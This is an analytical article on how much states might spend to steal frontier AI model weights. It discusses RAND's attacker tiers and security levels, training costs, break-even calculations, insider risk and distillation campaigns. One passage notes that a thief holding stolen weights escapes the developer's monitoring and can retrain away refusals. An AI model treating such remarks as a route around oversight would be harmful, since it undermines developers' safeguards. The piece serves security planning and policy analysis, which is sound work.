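# How much states would spend to steal frontier AI model weights

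## What is being estimated

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. To train a large language model, a company runs an enormous amount of text through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its output. The trained model's abilities depend almost entirely on those numbers. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the company's consent. This makes the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Several analysts have estimated how much a state would spend to get them. Their estimates range from a few million dollars to a billion or more.

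Some of that spread is real disagreement. Some of it comes from people putting a price on different things.

### What the file holds and what a thief still needs

In a 2024 report on how AI companies could protect their models, the American research organisation RAND focused on the weights because every costly input to a model ends up in them. One input is computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of years of processor time to train, according to RAND, at a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The other inputs are the training data, rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4, and the many improvements in method that a company's researchers make along the way. A rival who wants to reproduce the weights has to assemble all of this again, while a thief only has to copy a file. RAND notes that the file's size, which runs to terabytes, helps the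 defender because large transfers are easier to notice and block.

Those two models are now old, and the sums never covered the full cost of making them. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a thief bypasses "at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably a lot more once one counts the talent and infrastructure that direct training costs leave out. The gap between reported training costs and total spending can be wide. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, while outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

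To use stolen weights, a thief needs inference compute, the chips and power that run a trained model. RAND put the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is trivial for a single user, but a state that wanted to serve a whole economy would need a great many chips. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the network that the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might infer it from the weights, and that it was harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know. Nevo added that a thief needs some skill in machine learning, and called all of these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

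Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's controls. The developer can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off, but it can't do either to a thief running a copy on other machines. The thief can also retrain the model to answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the weights, which give their holder a working model at once, from the techniques behind them, which give the capacity to build the next one. A thief who takes only the weights therefore has a model that will become outdated. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears, and Nevo said it depends on the purpose. Ageing matters in a contest over economic strength, although a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. For someone who wants to do a particular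 terrible thing with a model that is capable of it, the arrival of a better model a few months later changes nothing. The value of the weights to a state therefore depends partly on what it wants them for.

### Four sums of money

"A state would spend $100 million to steal a frontier model" could be a claim about any of four amounts.

The amount a state "would spend" could mean its *willingness to pay*, which is the most it would spend on the weights before it preferred to go without or use another route. This depends on what the state would gain and on its alternatives, such as training its own model or downloading a free one. One of the few explicit figures comes from a blog post by Banerjee, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which raises the possibility that a thief could sell the weights to other states that "might be willing to pay $100M+". Banerjee then gives reasons to doubt this. If the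 best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the stolen weights add little. The buyer could not easily make money by selling access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and could undercut it. The weights also teach the buyer little about how to make a better model. However, Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be worth a lot if it greatly speeds up AI research. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and the $100 million figure is a guess, but the arguments are relevant to willingness to pay because they all concern what the buyer would gain.

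None of those considerations changes the *attack cost*, which is what a theft would cost given the target's defences. A very valuable model behind weak defences is cheap to steal. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. Stealing weights takes more than breaking into the company, but the case illustrates that a target's value does not determine the cost of getting in.

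The cost of an attack can also mean either the full cost of building the capability and carrying out the attack or the marginal cost of one more operation, and published figures do not always make clear which they give. Analysts often add up the cost of an attack's parts, such as the $500,000 RAND uses as an illustrative cost of buying or developing an exploit for one flaw in the Chrome browser. This method overstates the cost to a state agency, which already employs the staff and maintains the tools, and can use them many times. RAND judges that the agency's marginal cost is much lower than the full cost.

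Another quantity is the *budget an agency could assign* to a single operation. RAND's tiers of attacker resources, which run from $1,000 to $1 billion, describe what each class of operation could draw on. An agency that could draw on $1 billion may not think a set of weights is worth that much. A state may also value the weights at more than it can spend. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends roughly $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations in all, or 10 to 20 percent of its military budget. Its leaders might value a frontier model at $1 billion but be unable to put that much into one theft without taking money from the rest of the armed forces.

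The last quantity is *actual spending*, the amount states have spent. Outsiders see very little of it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public cases are therefore a poor sample, probably skewed towards cheaper and clumsier attacks.

These amounts can be far apart. If a state would pay up to $1 billion for a model's weights but can steal them for $5 million, it spends only $5 million. The table extends this example with other invented figures and assumes, for simplicity, that every attempt succeeds.

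| Situation | Willingness to pay | Budget available | Attack cost | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | $1 billion | $100 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Better defences | $1 billion | $100 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Defences beyond the agency's means | $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| Same defences, richer agency | $1 billion | $2 billion | $300 million | $300 million |
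| Weak defences, but little use for the model | $3 million | $100 million | $5 million | Nothing |

The last column assumes that the state pays the attack cost if it is within both the state's willingness to pay and its available budget, and otherwise does not attack. In the first four rows, the state wants the model equally, but its spending ranges from $0 to $300 million.

This limits what anyone can learn from behaviour. A theft that cost $5 million shows that the weights were worth at least $5 million to the thief and gives no upper limit. The absence of a theft is harder still to read, because a high attack cost, a small budget and a lack of interest all look the same from outside. (So does a theft that nobody noticed.)

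The cost of an attack and the value of its target are easy to confuse. In *So you want to steal a model?*, the blogger zeetwii assumes 8,000 tokens for each of the 16 million interactions in a campaign flagged by the AI company Anthropic, and estimates that it cost $3.2 million, or $25 per million tokens. The post then compares that cost with the value of a model "that could potentially be worth billions of dollars". The comparison is sound, but the $3.2 million measures neither what a state thinks a frontier model is worth nor the price of stealing weights. The campaign used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and the weights never left the company. From the gap between cost and value, zeetwii concludes that doubling the price of access would not deter a state or a large company, because the cost would still be tiny compared with the gain.

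RAND's work deliberately mixes the quantities in one place. Its experts scored how feasible various kinds of attack were for each tier of attacker. The definition of a successful attack required that the weakness exist, that the attacker be able to exploit it, and that the attacker be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. This is a sensible way to produce a practical score for a security team, but nobody can recover from the scores what the experts thought about willingness alone.

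### Why the guess matters to a developer

A company decides which attackers it wants to stop and buys protection to match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say explicitly that RAND's framework describes what a company would have to do if it wanted to protect something against an attacker of a given capacity. They leave the choice of attacker to the company, which has to guess what that attacker can and will spend.

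A wrong guess can hurt a company whether it is too high or too low. According to Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official whose views Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, better protection would require companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive information. Those measures could slow the development of new models. A company that prepares for a billion-dollar operation that never comes may therefore delay its own work for no benefit, while one that prepares only for criminals may lose its weights to a government.

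Developers choose in writing which attackers their security must stop. Anthropic's policy (2023) ties its safeguards to the capabilities of its models. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, and any state-compromised insiders, from the attackers that its security standard at the time had to stop. The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

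The question became more pressing in December 2026, when the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels of defence. According to Mehta's account of that story, such defences may work against criminals but could fall short against skilled, state-backed hackers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal also reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats state attackers who use novel chains of undiscovered software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and adds that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

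A company in this position needs to estimate the lower of two amounts: what the state would be willing to pay and what its agency could assign to the theft. Defences keep the state out when they raise the cost of an attack above that amount. Defences that raise the cost to $60 million are enough if the amount is $50 million, but if it is $500 million, they only make the theft more expensive. Past spending is a poor substitute for this estimate, because a run of cheap thefts may reflect the victims' weak defences more than the thieves' limits. The relevant cost is the attack's marginal cost, which for an experienced agency may be far below what a consultant would quote for building the same attack from scratch.

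### The range of answers

Published estimates rest on several kinds of evidence. Expert-defined tiers give the widest range, with $1 billion at the top. Estimates based on the cost of training a model can be as low as a few million dollars. Government subsidies for chips and AI suggest that states would spend much more, since they already pay those sums to compete in AI. Past intelligence operations show what states have paid for other kinds of secrets. In scenarios where AI decides the balance of power, a state would be willing to pay whatever it can raise. The last kind of evidence is observed behaviour, most of which so far concerns cheaper routes than stealing weights. For example, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models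 on a large scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

No state has disclosed what it would spend to steal a frontier model's weights, and all the published figures are judgements. RAND drew up its tiers in consultation with experts. The experts it interviewed about specific kinds of attack agreed much less about the most capable attackers than about ordinary criminals. Others have reasoned from analogy or guessed.

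## RAND's tiers of attacker resources, from $1,000 to $1 billion

The $1 billion at the top of the published range comes from a classification of attackers in RAND's 2024 report. AI companies had begun to publish policies that tied a model's security to its capabilities, but they had no shared way to describe the attackers they wanted to stop. RAND sorted attacking operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each tier with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

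### The five tiers

A tier describes the people, time and money available to one operation, and what the attacker has before starting. The budgets are upper limits.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools, no access to the target | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
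| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only insiders have access | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human spying | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the state's help, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
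| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND also gives each tier a title, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, but the definition takes precedence over the title. An intelligence service that assigns one officer to a target for a few weeks with $10,000 is running something close to an OC2 operation, even if the service could do far more. The headcounts are also only a guide, because an operation belongs in a tier if it is roughly as capable as the team described, or less so. A few people directing AI agents might therefore count as an OC4 operation while costing much less than 100 salaries.

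OC3 includes both a ten-person criminal team and a single employee. The employee has far less money and expertise but may already have access to sensitive systems, as a senior researcher would. RAND groups them because a company needs a comparable investment to defend against either. The tier has a $1 million ceiling, but an insider who copies a file may spend almost nothing.

### How RAND produced them

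RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts with experience at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The other six, fewer than one in five, were government national security staff who specialised in information security, the part of government likely to know most about how states run such operations.

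The interviews contributed more to the rest of the study than to the dollar figures. In its methodology chapter, RAND says only that it developed the tiers in consultation with experts, as thresholds along a continuum. It gives no calculation for the five budgets, which are all powers of ten. They look like orders of magnitude that experts found reasonable, so the difference between $1 billion and, say, $700 million isn't meaningful.

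To assess feasibility, RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a company and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation from each tier was to succeed with each one. It then showed them its tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rounded to whole numbers, rather than true averages. RAND threw out opinions that the record contradicted, such as a claim that a type of attacker could not do something it had already done.

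The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1. So even a score that gives an OC4 operation a good chance of success doesn't measure its chance against a developer with much stronger defences, which anyone estimating the cost of a theft would need to know.

### The matching levels of defence

RAND defined each security level (SL) as the protection needed against the corresponding tier of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states' agencies, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

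RAND used the feasibility scores to turn these goals into lists of measures. A measure against an attack first appears at the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier could feasibly carry out that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals and insiders can leave them aside. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5.

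The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5, which cover the attackers with the largest budgets, so the top of the scale is its least reliable part. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, in which case a state could spend $1 billion on a theft and still fail. Others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation, so the only limit would be how much the state wanted the weights.

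RAND is also more cautious in describing the top level. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations it faces, but one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that RAND uses numbers to define the attackers but gives no probability for "likely". Without one, a company can't work out how much an attacker would have to spend for a given chance of success. Others have had to supply their own. For example, Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, requires a 95 percent chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights within two months.

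### What the budgets measure

Each tier describes the resources available to an operation, not what a state would pay for a model's weights. The definition of OC5 doesn't mention AI, and the same 1,000 people and $1 billion could be used to steal a submarine design.

The budgets seem to roughly match the cost of the people. In OC4, 100 people work for a year on $10 million, or $100,000 each. RAND gives the duration only as "several months" for OC3 and "years" for OC5, so those calculations need an assumption. If the ten people in OC3 work for six months, $1 million comes to $200,000 per person per year. If the 1,000 people in OC5 work for four years, $1 billion comes to $250,000 per person per year. RAND doesn't specify whether the budget covers salaries. If it does, an OC4 operation would have little left for anything else. In either case, the budgets grow with the size of the team and don't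 depend on the value of the target.

The dollar figures also leave out most of what makes a state dangerous. The $1 billion is for "the specific operation", and the attacker already has infrastructure and access that took decades to build. An OC5 operation therefore draws on resources worth much more than $1 billion. A newcomer with $1 billion in cash would have to buy or build all of that first, and some of it (legal cover, access to communications networks) is not for sale.

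RAND stresses that an agency's marginal cost is much lower than the full cost of an attack. Suppose an agency spends $20 million to find a flaw in widely used software and then uses it in 40 operations. The average discovery cost is $500,000 per operation, but one more operation may add little cost because the agency has already paid for the discovery.

It is not zero, though. RAND points out that every use risks exposing the flaw, after which the agency may lose it for all its other work. If the flaw would be worth another $20 million in future operations, and one more use has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the expected loss is $1 million. An agency that wanted a frontier model badly enough might accept a much higher chance of exposure, or risk several flaws at once. The operation's budget would not include the expected loss, but it is a real cost to the state, and the risk the state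 accepts is a sign of how much it values the target.

Even so, a state that had to build all its own tools might need an OC5 budget for a theft that an experienced agency could carry out with existing tools on an OC4 budget.

### The gap between $10 million and $1 billion

The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Under the four-year assumption, the last increase comes from ten times as many people working four times as long, with two and a half times as much money per person per year.

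Most of the sums a state might plausibly spend on a theft of this kind fall between the OC4 ceiling of $10 million and the OC5 ceiling of $1 billion. On budget alone, a $50 million operation and a $500 million operation both count as OC5, even though defences that keep out the first may fail against the second.

RAND acknowledges this limitation, presenting the tiers as simplified points on a continuum and inviting readers to adjust their defences if the attackers they expect fall in between. But adjusting is difficult. Moving from SL4 to SL5 means keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when a product needs them. Some experts thought it also required cutting the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unjustified. No level is designed for a $100 million operation, so a company that expects one can prepare for an attacker with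 either $10 million or $1 billion.

RAND's tiers also combine money with people, skill, time, infrastructure and access on a single scale, where each tier includes everything in the tiers below. Real attackers can be strong in some of these and weak in others. A rich state with a young intelligence service, for example, might be able to spend $300 million but have no access established decades ago. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by rating attackers separately on six attributes, including financial capacity, infrastructure and time horizon.

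Zhang also derives the tiers for these attributes from published work on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity and, where there is little of it, from empirical data. The taxonomy does not estimate the price of weights, because it concerns people who might misuse a model, especially an openly released one, for attacks with weapons or computers. But it illustrates the choice between relying on the public record and relying on expert judgement. Figures based on the public record have evidence behind them, but they will be too low if the most expensive operations stay secret. Experts can allow for secret operations, but their estimates are very hard to check.

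A state could also spend a sum inside the gap by repeating smaller operations. RAND notes that its scores apply to a single operation and that many attempts together are more likely to succeed. Suppose that a company stops 95 percent of OC4 attempts, the standard that Dean uses. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. At the ceiling of $10 million each, 20 attempts cost $200 million. If the agency stops as soon as it succeeds, and gives up after 20 failures, it can expect to spend about $128 million.

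The assumption of independence tends to overstate the attacker's chances. A failed attempt may alert the company, which can then close the route that the agency was using. And if OC4 methods cannot defeat the company's defences, all twenty attempts will fail. Still, a company that can stop a single OC4 operation may not be able to stop a state willing to pay for many.

### What a hundred operations a year would cost

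RAND says in its definition of OC4 that the top cyber-capable states can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. At the $10 million ceiling, 100 operations would cost $1 billion a year. A single OC5 operation can also cost up to $1 billion, but spread over several years.

A hundred such operations would also occupy 10,000 people, which is a lot, but not for the largest states. RAND cites testimony by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Some or most of those 231 may have been far smaller than OC4 operations, so the report is evidence that a state could run a hundred operations, but not that it could afford a hundred at the OC4 level.

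If the arithmetic is right, a leading state could fund an OC5 operation from what it already spends on ordinary operations. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, enough to pay for 25 of the 100 OC4 operations. The agency would have to believe that one set of weights was worth giving up a quarter of its routine work for those four years. RAND says that even the most advanced states carry out OC5 operations infrequently.

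The result depends heavily on the $10 million ceiling, because an operation described as costing "up to $10 million" could cost only $1 million. RAND gives no average. If the average OC4 operation costs $2 million, the programme of 100 costs $200 million a year. Spending $250 million a year on one theft would then exceed the programme's entire budget, and the agency would need extra funds from its government. RAND also doesn't make clear whether each of the top states can carry out 100 operations a year or whether that is their combined total. Dean takes 100 to be the worldwide total, which would divide the $1 billion among several states.

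For these reasons the calculation can't establish what any state spends. It does suggest that a state with a large cyber programme could afford $1 billion over several years, and that the decision to spend it would depend on what the agency had to give up.

### Whether OC5 covers a state's highest priorities

OC5, the top tier of RAND's scale, has a budget of $1 billion. Two readers argued over whether that is the most any state would spend, in the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong about what to do once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

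One of them wanted AI companies to reach SL5, which they took to mean an 80 to 90 percent chance of protecting the weights for two years against a Chinese effort with top-three priority. The other asked whether this meant the top three priorities of the entire Chinese state, on a level with the state's survival and above regaining Taiwan. They wrote that no security measures, RAND's or any others, would give a company 80 percent protection against such an effort for two years. The first commenter replied that they had meant the three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year, and quoted the definition of OC5. The second agreed that this was a lower bar, but still thought it unreasonable to expect a company to protect a file in use from such an attack for two years.

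The definition supports the first commenter's reading. It refers to the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most, and a state's most important spying operation in a given year can rank far below its most important goals. States spend much more than $1 billion on what they consider matters of survival. If a government came to see a frontier model as one, the OC5 budget would not limit it. The first commenter similarly said that soon after needing SL5, a company might face an attack of unprecedented effort and need security beyond SL5.

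The $1 billion figure is a judgement about the largest operations the experts had in mind in 2024, when no state was known to have treated an AI model as a top national priority. A typical theft would cost less, but $1 billion may not be the most a determined state would pay.

### How later work has reused the tiers

Several documents since 2024 have repeated the same $1 billion estimate. In a 2026 RAND study of the techniques behind AI models, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five definitions with the budgets unchanged. They added a new set of defences, ISL1 to ISL5, for what they call algorithmic insights, and renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights. A company might reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights.

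For this study, 20 experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten remotely in their own time. They gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each tier could carry out each attack and whether a defence would help. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets to find where a proposed security level was too weak or stricter than necessary. Before the workshop, they had also asked the experts to evaluate the attackers' capacities. The budgets stayed the same, which may mean the experts found them acceptable, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer no new evidence for the figures and explicitly decline to estimate the impact of any theft.

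Their results do strengthen the case against treating a tier's budget as the price of an attack. They catalogued 44 ways of obtaining insights, and the experts judged several of them feasible even for OC1, mainly because these methods depend on mistakes by the victim. For example, an employee may talk too freely at a conference. An agency with an OC5 budget can exploit such mistakes as easily as an amateur can, so it would have no reason to spend $1 billion where $1,000 is enough.

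Other researchers have used RAND's tiers as ready-made attacker profiles. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models risks ranging from amateur fraud to state espionage and assigns each attacker a tier. Some of its profiles turn RAND's upper limits into typical amounts, giving a small criminal group "around $10,000" and a ransomware syndicate "around $1m" where RAND wrote "up to". This may matter little in a model of ransomware, because the profile also includes the ransom the attackers hope for, about $100,000 on average. Making the same change to OC5 would turn an upper limit on an operation's budget into a forecast of what a state will spend.

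RAND's figure has also begun to shape proposed security requirements for AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for data centres, staff and hardware that could withstand an OC5 operation. Its authors work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Their threat model uses the same 1,000 people and budget of up to $1 billion, and the standard is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating its AI research. They argue that the economic and geopolitical stakes would give states strong incentives to steal such a company's models, but they do not estimate what those incentives are worth in money.

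## Estimates from the cost of training a model

Training costs can be used to estimate what a model's weights are worth without asking experts what an attacker could spend. Creating a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a state that can steal the weights for a few million spends far less than it would to create the model itself. The low end of the published range comes from this comparison.

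Sella Nevo made a version of this argument when he said that a thief bypasses at least hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. In the same interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said that the weights "are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars", to explain why someone might bribe or extort an employee to get them. The second claim is stronger, because something can be worth much more or much less to a thief than it cost to make.

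RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told a US Senate subcommittee that he worried most about people using AI to develop new cyber weapons and bioweapons (Matheny, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He thought they would most likely do this with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips. He asked for security requirements at the leading AI companies and for export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Export controls make security more important, since a country that can't buy the chips to train a model has more reason to steal one.

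### What a frontier model costs to train

Nevo's figures, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, are out of date. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run over time, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 after adjusting for inflation. It had about doubled every year.

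Ten times $78 million is $780 million, but the current figure may be lower. Poleg's chart counts only the share of the chips' purchase price that a training run uses up. Pricing the chips at cloud rental rates gives costs about twice as high, on average. If the $78 million came from rental rates, the comparable figure for 2026 is nearer $400 million.

Some reported costs are much higher. *Protecting Our Edge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop, 17 times as much as GPT-4. This implies about $118 million for GPT-4, about 50% more than Nevo's figure, so the reports probably include more costs than he did. If no single training run has yet cost $1 billion, most of the $2 billion must have been spent on something other than one training run.

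A state that wanted to build an equivalent model from nothing would have to pay for some experiments as well as the final training run, though it could avoid the dead ends that other researchers have already described. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research and development at $4 billion, with $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research. This total covers both experiments and final training runs, and Epoch AI warns that it rests on press projections and is quite uncertain.

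DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is at the other extreme. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives its reported training cost as roughly $6 million, for reasoning abilities that appeared competitive with those of OpenAI's o1. CSIS attributes the low cost to distillation from ChatGPT, and the figure, like the one DeepSeek gave for V3, is far below what the company has spent on hardware. Still, an estimate based on training cost depends heavily on whose costs the analyst counts, because a follower may be able to match a model for a small fraction of what its developer paid.

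### The break-even probability

An attempted theft costs money even if it fails, so a state has to consider the chance of success. If an attempt costs C and has probability p of obtaining weights worth V, its expected gain is pV − C, which is positive when p is greater than C/V. A $5 million attempt on weights worth $500 million is therefore worthwhile on average if its chance of success is above 1 percent.

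The table gives the break-even probability for two attack costs, using different training and development figures as the value of the weights.

| Figure used as the value | Amount | Break-even for a $5 million attack | Break-even for a $50 million attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported training cost for R1 | $6 million | 83% | Never worthwhile |
| GPT-4's training cost | $78 million | 6.4% | 64% |
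| Gemini Ultra's training cost | $200 million | 2.5% | 25% |
| A 2026 frontier run, assumed to cost $500 million | $500 million | 1% | 10% |
| Reported development cost of GPT-5 | $2 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 | $4 billion | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Except in the first row, a $5 million attempt needs only a small chance of success. An example from Nevo's interview suggests how easily a state might have one. He doubts that the head of an AI company could name 50 employees and be 98 percent confident in each of them. If 50 such people had full access to the weights and each decided independently whether to leak them, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Nevo chose the 98 percent to make a point about trust and didn't measure it, and a company can give far fewer people access. Still, the result is so far above 1 percent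 that the assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

The attack cost in this calculation should include the state's expected losses as well as its spending. If the state spends $5 million on an attempt and expects to lose another $20 million through exposed tools and diplomatic retaliation, the total cost is $25 million, and the break-even probability for a $500 million payoff rises to 5 percent.

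Better defences can raise the cost of an attack and lower its chance of success. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of how to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, concludes that raising the cost of acquisition changes the decision for actors near the margin. In the table, raising the cost of an attack from $5 million to $50 million raises the break-even probability for a $500 million payoff from 1 percent to 10 percent. An agency that expects a 5 percent chance of success would then give up, but one that expects a 50 percent chance would still go ahead.

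None of this shows the most that a state would spend. The bargain argument shows that the gain would justify a small cost, but the gain would also justify many larger ones. A state that put its chance of success at 50 percent and valued the weights at $500 million would break even, on average, by spending $250 million.

A sensible agency also would not spend up to its break-even point if a cheaper operation was nearly as good. For example, it might have a 20 percent chance of success if it spends $5 million, 40 percent if it spends $50 million and 50 percent if it spends $200 million. If the weights are worth $500 million, its expected gains after costs are $95 million, $150 million and $50 million. All three operations are better than doing nothing, but the agency should choose the $50 million one. The largest would cost another $150 million and add only $50 million in expected value. The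 most a state would be willing to pay may therefore be much higher than what it would choose to spend, even before considering budget limits.

### When training cost overstates the value

These calculations treat the cost of training as the value of the weights. But the most a state would pay for a guaranteed copy of the weights is the lower of what it would gain from the model and what it would cost to get an equivalent some other way (the replacement cost). Suppose training an equivalent would cost $500 million. A state that would gain $2 billion from the model should pay up to $500 million for the weights, since it could train its own for that amount. A state that would gain only $50 million should pay no more than that. Stealing the weights would not save it $500 million, because it would never have spent that money on training.

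China may be closer to the second case than the bargain argument assumes. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) argued that American companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China tries to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many purposes. China also blocks American AI services within its borders. The United States loosened its export controls in late 2025, but the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips.

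Lohn also thinks China's leaders may distrust foreign models. A developer can build its own view of the world into a model, or plant a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant one. A state that suspected this would value stolen weights less, or have to spend money checking them. For reasons like these, he calls China's incentives to steal American AI mixed, and says they were limited until recently.

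A state may also be able to get most of what it wants without stealing. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. If so, a theft would move China forward by roughly half a year, and the relevant replacement cost is what China would have to spend to close that gap itself.

That cost falls quickly. RAND estimates that better algorithms alone let a developer do roughly three times as much each year with the same computing power. At that rate, and with chip prices unchanged, matching a model that cost $500 million would cost about $290 million after six months, $167 million after a year and $56 million after two years. A state would therefore pay much less than $500 million for the weights, unless it stood to lose a lot by going without the model in the meantime. The calculation assumes that the state learns of the new methods and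 has the chips to use them.

### When training cost understates the value

The bargain argument can also underestimate what a state would pay. If export controls keep a state from getting the chips to train a frontier model, it can't buy an equivalent for $500 million, and the only limit on what it would pay is what it would gain from the model. The state in the earlier example that would gain $2 billion could reasonably pay $2 billion for weights that cost their developer a quarter as much.

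*DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, by the American advocacy group ARI, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the problem has "never been funding, but the export control on advanced chips." Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee, listed capital as a Chinese weakness alongside talent and semiconductors, and argued that all three push China towards illegitimate means. Liang and Mahmood disagree about money, but both consider the shortage of chips important, and a training cost in dollars doesn't capture that shortage.

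According to Lohn, Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. This suggests that a determined buyer can still get some computing power despite the controls, but at a higher price and with more delay. Sytsma concludes that export controls can delay the spread of a technology but may not contain it permanently. How far the value of stolen weights exceeds their training cost therefore depends on how long the controls would otherwise hold the state back and how much that delay would harm it.

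The chip shortage also makes stolen weights less useful, because the state may be unable to run the model widely. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, describes how Chinese developers could ease this problem by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They would then benefit from billions of dollars of American research and infrastructure while avoiding the chip controls. The smaller models would probably lose some of the original's abilities, so the state would still pay less for the weights than if it had all the chips it wanted.

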